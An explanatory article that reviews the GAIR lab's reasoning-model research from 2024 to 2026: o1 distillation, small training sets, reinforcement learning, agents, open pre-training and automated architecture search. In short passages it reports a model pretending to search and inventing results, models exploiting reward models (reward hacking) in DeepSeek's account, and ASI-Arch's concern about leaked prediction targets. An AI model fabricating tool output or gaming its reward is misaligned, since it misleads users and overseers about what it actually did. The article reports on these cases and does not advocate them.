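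The GAIR team started from Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba with 72 billion parameters. For training, they selected Olympiad-level problems with numerical answers, leaving out proofs and problems that depended on images. They first fine-tuned the model on existing solutions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten in more detail, then on tens of thousands of long chains of reasoning distilled from o1.

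| Model | AIME 2024 | Average tokens, AIME | MATH500 | Average tokens, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIR's 72B model | 13 of 30 | 8,016 | 87.2% | 2,235 |
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 9,083 | 85.5% | 1,501 |
| o1-mini | 21 of 30 | 9,903 | 90.0% | 944 |

The report's title says the team surpassed o1-preview, but on AIME the difference was one problem. A model with a 40 percent chance of solving each of 30 problems will typically vary by two or three problems from one attempt to the next. OpenAI's launch post also gives o1-preview an average of 44.6 percent on the same contest, slightly above the 43.3 percent (13 of 30) for GAIR's model. The two models seem to have been about equally good at AIME, and o1-mini seems to have been much better than both. On MATH500, GAIR's model led o1-preview by less than two points and used about 50 percent more tokens.

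It is also unclear how much of this came from distillation rather than the model's existing ability, because the team did not report scores for the 72B model before it was trained on o1's output. Still, reaching o1-preview's level within about ten weeks of its release, using only standard fine-tuning, was notable.

### Effects outside mathematics

The team also tested whether training on mathematical long thoughts changes a model's behaviour outside mathematics. They trained a different model, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on 10,750 question-and-answer pairs. They made these pairs by selecting about 5,000 distilled examples that contained reflection and adding Chinese translations.

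The safety test used 600 questions, 200 from each of three existing sets, and the lab's own Safety-J judged the answers. The combined score fell from 94.3 to 93.0 percent, a difference of eight answers. The decline came entirely from WildSafety, where the score fell from 92 to 86.5 percent. Scores on Flames rose from 91 to 92.5 percent, and DiaSafety stayed at 100.

One Flames question, about storing and charging an electric bicycle in an apartment building's corridor, shows how longer reasoning might help. The original model gave advice about locks and theft, while the retrained one began with the risk of fire. But the WildSafety result suggests, as the team also concluded, that longer reasoning doesn't replace training aimed specifically at safety.

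The retrained model's score for resisting sycophancy, the tendency to accept a user's false assumptions, rose from 89.70 to 92.65 percent. In one case the user wrongly assumed that the Pearl River was China's second-longest river, and the retrained model corrected this to the Yellow River. But on ordinary questions from the same Chinese benchmark, factual accuracy fell from 69.08 to 62.65 percent. The model sometimes pretended to use a search engine and made up the results. The team saw these attempts as promising if the model later gained a real search tool. They may be right, but inventing search results is a serious fault in a model without one.

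Three experts rated the retrained model higher on 100 open-ended requests. The gain was clearest on one set, where its average score rose from 77.2 to 87.2 out of 100. The training probably made answers more thorough and better organised, but no more factual.

### The argument over disclosure

Huang and colleagues warned that if distillation could produce an o1-like model as easily as it had for them, a laboratory could use it secretly and present the result as an independent technical advance. Other researchers would then misjudge the field's progress and have little to build on.

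They also objected to relying on distillation even when researchers disclose it. A distilled model, they argued, can't surpass the model that taught it. Groups that depend on distillation may neglect the search methods and computing infrastructure needed to make new advances, and their students may learn to write prompts without learning how to solve problems from first principles. They called distillation a valuable tool but wanted laboratories to balance it with more fundamental work.

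The case for disclosure is strong. The claim that undisclosed distillation was widespread is less well supported, since Part 2 does not show that any particular competitor had done it. The claim about a ceiling is also too absolute, because a student model that also learns from checked answers or reinforcement learning has a source of information besides its teacher.

To compare projects, the team created a 100-point Technical Transparency Index, with 14 points for data, 33 for methods, 24 for evaluation and 29 for open resources such as code and model weights. It consists of yes-or-no questions, and a project can earn points by stating that it did not use a technique. Part 2 scored 79 and Part 1 scored 76. The next highest-scoring project, Open O1, scored 33, and DeepSeek-R1-Lite, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 20.

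The result calls for caution because the lab designed the test and scored its own work, which came first. The text also describes Part 2's 79 points as a "perfect transparency score", although Part 2 lost 4 points for data and 17 for open resources. The team says in a footnote on the first page that, because of OpenAI's terms of use, its distillation "will not be fully disclosed publicly".

The full 33 points for methods are especially hard to justify. The criteria include a complete account of a project's training settings, computing hardware and method of generating long thoughts, as well as tests of what each component contributed. Part 2 omits the exact number of distilled examples and the learning rate, and it reports no such tests. The team was more open than most competitors about having used distillation, but outsiders could not have repeated its experiment from the report.

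### Part 3 and medicine

The third report, *O1 Replication Journey – Part 3* (Huang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), posted on 11 January 2025, applied distillation to medical questions. The team trained models on 500 examples from o1 and tested them on two sets of exam questions and one set of difficult clinical cases. Average accuracy rose by about 6 points for Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, and by 11.4 for Qwen2.5-72B. Training Qwen2.5-72B on ordinary step-by-step answers from GPT-4o raised its accuracy by about 5 points, so o1's long reasoning accounts for only part of the gain. Several models with 7 or 20 billion parameters did worse when prompted to reason step by step, and the team suggested that long reasoning requires enough medical knowledge. A later paper from a different group, *m1* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found that longer reasoning consistently helped on medical tasks,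 including for small models trained to use it.

### DeepSeek-R1

Later that month, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published a method for training a reasoning model that needed neither a tree of steps nor a collection of journeys. The company applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and simple rules checked whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. The training algorithm then compared each answer's reward, *r*, with the rewards of the whole group:

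$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point, and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so *A* is about 1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely, without scoring individual steps.

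DeepSeek reports in the paper's January 2026 revision that this raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. During training, the model reasoned at greater length and began to reflect, check its work and try alternative approaches, which Qin and colleagues had built into their training examples by hand.

DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI models, so the model may already have picked up such reasoning from them. To address this, the company ran a similar experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Some of the ability can therefore develop without examples from o1.

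DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and tree search, the two main tools of Part 1, and listed both among its unsuccessful attempts. It found that the steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to judge as correct or incorrect. A model in training also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking. Tree search was difficult because a text can continue in vastly more ways than a game of chess, and because DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search.

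These failures don't directly refute journey learning. GAIR used its tree to prepare a fixed set of examples and did not run reinforcement learning against the step scores, so reward hacking was much less of a concern. It avoided the problem of defining steps by using Abel's numbered lines, and used o1-mini to judge them. DeepSeek cautioned that its failures did not prove these methods unworkable, and found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers.

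DeepSeek's results show that the elaborate part of Part 1's method was unnecessary for producing long thoughts, at least with a large enough model. Qin and colleagues had identified an important behaviour, but they were probably wrong to treat training on complete journeys as the key to it. OpenAI's launch post had pointed to reinforcement learning, which Part 1 mostly left for future work.

GAIR probably could not have followed DeepSeek's route in October 2024. DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model, the size used in Part 1, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size distilled from the finished R1 scored 72.6 percent. For a university laboratory with limited computing power, distillation, the shortcut that Part 2 warned against, was often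 the better choice. GAIR's next project, LIMO, again relied on supervised fine-tuning.

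## Small training sets, reinforcement learning and agents, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek published R1, GAIR released LIMO, short for "Less is More for Reasoning". Like the o1 reports, the project used supervised fine-tuning on long thoughts, but with only about 800 examples. Most researchers expected hard mathematics to need tens or hundreds of thousands. The name recalls LIMA, a 2023 paper Liu co-wrote. LIMA found that a thousand carefully chosen examples were enough to teach a model to follow instructions.

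Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) hypothesized in *LIMO* that a few examples are enough to teach a model to use its knowledge, provided that it already has the relevant knowledge from pre-training and the examples show it how to reason at length.

The paper has two main versions. The first used 817 examples and scored 57.1 percent on AIME 2024 and 94.8 percent on MATH500, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In July 2025 the team released a revised paper with a new set of 800 examples and a better model. The LIMO figures below come from the revised paper unless stated otherwise.

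### How LIMO chose its examples

Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems from public datasets, old AIME papers and Chinese exams. They discarded every problem that a small mathematics model solved within four attempts. A stronger model, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, then tried each remaining problem 32 times, and the team kept those it solved one to three times. This left 2,125 very hard but solvable problems.

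The solutions came from R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and the distilled model. LIMO is therefore another distillation project, though this time the team could use open models. To choose among the solutions, the team read many of them, listed the features of the good ones and turned the list into a scoring rule. Length counts for 30 percent of the score, words such as "check" and "verify" for 20 percent, tentative words such as "perhaps" for 25 percent, and connecting words such as "therefore" for 25 percent. The team took the best solution to each problem, then kept the 800 highest-scoring pairs of problems and solutions.

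This rule measures the style of a solution, not its logic. Models did better when the team trained them on higher-scoring solutions to the same 500 problems, so the score does seem to reflect something useful. But the rule favours longer solutions, and the higher-scoring ones may have come more often from the strongest teacher, so the test doesn't show whether style, length or the teacher made the difference.

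The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general model from Alibaba, for 15 passes over the 800 examples. For comparison, they trained copies of the same model on two much larger public datasets.

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 16.5% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
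| LIMO | 800 | 63.3% | 95.6% | 78.1% |

The improvement over the starting model is very large and extends to Chinese exams and university-level science questions. The comparison with bigger datasets is less convincing. NuminaMath contains ordinary step-by-step solutions, so it differs from LIMO in the length of its reasoning as well as in size (100,000 examples against 800). OpenThoughts is a fairer comparison because its solutions also came from R1, but it covers science, code and puzzles as well as mathematics. DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size, trained on about 800,000 examples, beat LIMO by nine points on AIME 2024.

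### Whether less really is more

Ye and colleagues also varied the number of training examples. The model scored 57.5 percent on AIME 2024 with 400 examples, 63.3 with 800 and 69.6 with 2,000. They describe this as diminishing returns beyond 800. But doubling the data from 400 to 800 added 5.8 points, and increasing it two and a half times to 2,000 added 6.3, so the gain per doubling shrank only slightly. The extra examples were also the ones their rule had ranked lower. Scores on MATH500 did level off, but they had little room left to rise.

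An independent test also found that both careful selection and more data helped. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) compared 1,000 randomly chosen long solutions with about 1,000 chosen for their similarity to the hard test questions. The score on those questions was 28.4 percent with the random set and 33.6 percent with the chosen set. Doubling the set to 2,000 raised the score more, by about 7 points, even though the selection had the unfair advantage of using the test questions.

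Most of the work is also not counted in the figure of 800. The team needed a strong reasoning model to attempt a huge pool of problems 32 times each, and the teacher models had gone through far more training than LIMO. Anyone who reuses LIMO's dataset can do the last stage of training with little compute, which is useful for a university group.

### LIMR and the choice of problems for reinforcement learning

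Later the same month, Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, asked the same question about reinforcement learning. RL needs only problems and their answers, not worked solutions. The team first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,523 problems from MATH and recorded the reward for each problem in each pass through the data. They then scored each problem by how closely its rewards followed the average:

$$\text{score}_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (m_k - r_{i,k})^2}{\sum_k (1 - m_k)^2}$$

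Here *r* with indices *i* and *k* is the reward on problem *i* in pass *k*, and *m* with index *k* is the average reward over all problems in that pass. Both sums run over every pass.

As an invented example, suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the average reward rises from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.7 over three passes. A problem with rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 scores 0.97. A problem the model always solves scores 0, because the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, and one it never solves scores −0.66. Selecting high scores therefore removes problems that are too easy or too hard and keeps those the model learns at a typical rate. Li and colleagues kept the 1,389 problems that scored above 0.6.

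| Problems used for RL | Number | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 16.7% | 52.4% | 52.5% |
| Full set | 8,523 | 32.5% | 76.6% | 61.9% |
| Random selection | 1,389 | 25.8% | 66.0% | 56.3% |
| LIMR selection | 1,389 | 32.5% | 78.0% | 63.8% |

Training on the selected problems worked as well as training on the full set. The paper says it can work better, but the lead on MATH500 is seven problems out of 500. The comparison with the random selection is more important, since that set had the same number of problems and did 12 points worse on MATH500. This is better evidence for selection than anything in LIMO, because the two sets differ only in how the team chose them.

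Computing the scores requires a training run on all 8,523 problems, so the method saves nothing the first time. It would save training later if other models could reuse the selected problems, but Li and colleagues tested only one model.

They also found a limit to LIMO. After fine-tuning on LIMO's original 817 examples, the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.0 percent on MATH500 and 15.8 percent on AIME 2024, the latter slightly below its score before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on s1, a similar set of 1,000 examples from another group, gave worse results. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) likewise notes that the smallest fine-tuning sets work best with larger models, while LIMR's method improved a small one.

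### What the base model already knew

LIMO's results depend heavily on the model it starts from. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B, an older model with the same design, on the same examples, it scored 9.2 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 63.3 percent for Qwen2.5. They attribute the difference to the better mathematical text in Qwen2.5's pre-training, which fits their hypothesis. But the difference could instead come from test problems that were already in Qwen2.5's training data.

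Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found strong evidence of this for the smaller Qwen2.5 models. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model behind LIMR, the first 60 percent of each MATH500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. It did the same for 20 percent of AIME 2024 problems, but for none from AIME 2025 or a set from May 2025, both newer than the model. A year earlier, GAIR's own leakage study had reported signs of the same problem in an early Qwen model.

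Wu and colleagues also trained the model with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right. Its MATH500 score still rose noticeably, while Llama gained little or got worse. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They conclude that RL on Qwen can partly work by helping the model recall what it has already seen. The usual chat format also lowers the Qwen base models' scores, so some of the apparent gain from RL may come from learning the format.

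This makes LIMR's rise from 52.4 to 78.0 percent on MATH500 hard to interpret. Its advantage over random selection is more reliable, since both versions started from the same model. But on AIME 2024, where there was less memorisation, that advantage is only about two problems out of 30.

LIMO holds up better because the model also did well on newer problems. Ye and colleagues removed problems that overlapped with the tests from their own examples, but this doesn't rule out overlap in Alibaba's training data. GAIR's code page, *LIMO* (2025), reports that the first version scored 44.6 percent on AIME 2025, which took place after the release of Qwen2.5. That is well below its 57.1 percent on the 2024 contest, and leakage or a harder 2025 paper may explain some of the gap, but the 2025 score is still far too high for memory to be the main explanation.

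*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, June 2025) examined the role of the base model more directly, by investigating why RL works so much better on Qwen than on Llama. The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter models from each family with the same RL. Qwen improved steadily, and its correct answers gradually grew longer. Llama tended to give a final answer at once and then repeat itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, and its scores hardly rose.

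The team then tried to fix Llama with mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning in which a base model continues training on a large amount of selected text. A high-quality collection of mathematical web pages helped later RL considerably, but a rival collection helped very little. Adding examples of long reasoning raised scores further but made RL unstable until the team increased the permitted answer length in stages. Models mid-trained on 70 billion and 100 billion tokens had similar scores before RL, but the one trained on more text did better afterward. Ordinary tests of a base model may therefore not show how well it will respond to RL.

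The final recipe used 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then 20 billion with a larger share of worked solutions. After RL, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model matched Qwen2.5 of the same size, which showed that other developers could correct the difference between the two families. The result doesn't isolate mathematical knowledge as the cause, because in the best version 30 percent of the second-stage text was long reasoning from DeepSeek's reasoning models. Llama was therefore also learning directly from a model that could already reason.

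OctoThinker shows a limit to "less is more". A few hundred examples can bring out an ability with little training, but the lab first had to train Llama on 220 billion more tokens.

### From mathematics to agents

The lab also trained models to act as agents. PC Agent (December 2024) learned to operate a desktop computer from recordings of people using one. ToRL (March 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models to write and run code while solving mathematics problems.

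*DeepResearcher* (April 2025) applied RL to research on the live web. Given a question, the model reasons about what information it needs, sends a query to a search engine and reads some of the results. It then either searches again or answers. The reward depends on whether the final answer matches the known one, so the model has to learn on its own which searches are useful.

Other groups had trained search agents with RL on fixed collections of documents, where every query returns a clean result immediately. On the live web, the team had to handle search request limits, slow connections, inconsistently formatted pages and sites that block automated visitors. The resulting agent outperformed both agents that relied on prompts alone and agents trained on fixed collections. It also learned to plan, compare several sources, change direction after a poor search and admit when it could not find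 an exact answer. The lab's earlier honesty project had directly trained this kind of admission.

Researchers still disagree about whether the live web is the best place to train research agents. *LiteResearcher* (2026) argues that the live web's noise and instability are the main obstacle to training them at larger scale, and trains them on a virtual copy of the web instead. A copy makes rewards more consistent, but the agent gets no practice with the faults it will meet on the real web.

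In September 2025 the lab applied its "less is more" idea to agents with *LIMI* (2025), which fine-tuned a model on a very small set of examples of agents at work. The paper reported a success rate of 74.6 percent on AgencyBench, compared with 47.4 percent for GLM-4.5, the best of the other models tested. The lab created AgencyBench, so this result needs outside confirmation more than LIMO's did.

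The paper on that test, *AgencyBench* (2026), followed in January. The test has 138 tasks in 32 realistic settings, and each task takes an average of about a million tokens and 90 tool calls. Such tasks usually need a person to give the agent feedback as it works, which makes testing slow and expensive, so the team set out to automate the feedback.

*daVinci-Dev*, also from January 2026, applied the lesson of OctoThinker to agents. Most code that models learn from is finished, while a programming agent has to find the right file, make a change, run the tests and respond to what goes wrong. The team therefore built mid-training text that follows this process. Some of it reconstructs the steps behind changes programmers proposed on GitHub, which gives wide coverage. The rest records agents working in real software projects, with genuine output from tools and tests.

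The team compared this approach with Kimi-Dev, an earlier open recipe, on SWE-Bench Verified, a test in which agents fix reported faults in real software. The approach got better results with 73.1 billion tokens, less than half as many as Kimi-Dev used. The hosting company Featherless lists scores of 58.5 percent on its page for *daVinci-Dev-72B* and 56.1 percent on its page for *daVinci-Dev-32B*.

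### Pre-training in the open

In March 2026 the lab moved to pretraining, the earliest and most expensive stage of training a model. For *daVinci-LLM* (2026), it trained a 3-billion-parameter base model from scratch on about 8 trillion tokens, according to the model card, GAIR's *davinci-llm-model*. That is roughly 850 times the size of MathPile.

The lab released the model's weights along with its data, intermediate versions and more than 200 experiments on choices such as the mixture of texts. The experiments include failed ones, according to the project page, GAIR's *daVinci-LLM*. The lab had promised much the same for the o1 project, and this release comes closer to keeping that promise.

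Part of the data preparation also follows Liu's 2022 argument for reorganising text before training. The team had a language model turn passages from engineering books into questions and answers, adding any context needed to make each question solvable on its own. They instructed the model to flag any passage that contained nothing suitable.

The lab reports that its model matches OLMo3-7B, an open model more than twice as large. Such comparisons depend on which tests are used, but outsiders can examine this one in unusual detail because both projects published their data.

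### AI that does AI research

The lab's boldest claims are about AI systems that design other AI systems. In July 2025 it published *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, named after the DeepMind program that defeated a world champion at Go. The paper now has a more modest title, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025).

Its system, ASI-Arch, searches for better forms of linear attention. In a standard Transformer, each token attends to every other token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation needed for attention. Linear attention keeps a compressed memory instead, so the computation only doubles, but it is difficult to do this without making the model worse.

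ASI-Arch works in a loop. A language model in the role of "Researcher" reads summaries of earlier designs, proposes a new one and writes the code. After automatic checks, an "Engineer" trains a model with the new design and tests it, and an "Analyzer" writes up the result for later rounds. The team identifies reward hacking as a risk, since a coding error could give a model access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. The system therefore explores many designs first, then verifies the promising ones.

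*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, March 2026) extended this loop to training data and learning algorithms. It added a store of human knowledge, which for the attention task held about 150 notes from 100 papers. Before each design, the system retrieves the notes and past results most relevant to its current direction. The store mainly speeds up the early rounds, while the method of choosing which past results to build on has more effect later.

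The attention search ran for 1,773 rounds and produced 1,350 candidates. Of these, 105 beat DeltaNet, a strong human design, and the best did so by 0.97 points. Xu and colleagues call this nearly three times the gain from recent human work, so the human gain was only about a third of a point. The 0.97 points also tends to overstate the best candidate's advantage, because picking the top scorer from 1,350 favours lucky results. SII had already publicised "over 100" designs from the team in 2025, so these designs may largely be the earlier system's result.

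The other gains are larger. Cleaning pre-training data with the system's methods raised the average score by 3.96 points and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by more than 18. The best new RL algorithms beat GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, by up to 11.67 points on AIME 2024, or three and a half problems out of 30. The system also improved a model that predicts how drugs interact with proteins, which suggests the approach isn't limited to AI research.

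Xu and colleagues built an automated search that can handle expensive experiments. That is already valuable, but they go too far in describing the whole as "a coherent, end-to-end closed loop for AI self-improvement". People chose each task and supplied the program that scored the candidates. The system stores lessons from its experiments, but the loop does not retrain the language model that proposes the designs. Evidence of self-improvement would require putting the discovered designs, data and algorithms into a new model and showing that it does better research.

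### Releases in mid-2026

*daVinci-kernel* (June 2026) trains a model to write faster CUDA kernels, the small programs that run on Nvidia's chips. The model selects useful techniques from a library, writes and revises the code, and turns its successes into new library entries. It learns all three jobs together through RL. In July, GAIR's Hugging Face page listed a new paper on models that misread data in tables.

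Very little of the lab's work since 2025 is about alignment or safety. In 2023 and 2024 it produced Auto-J, Safety-J and two projects on honesty. Its newer tests mostly measure whether agents can complete useful work. For example, GAIR's list of code releases from May 2026 includes AcademiClaw, a set of 80 academic tasks contributed by university students. The paper on tables concerns reliability, and the architecture-discovery paper discusses reward hacking mainly as a threat to its own search results.
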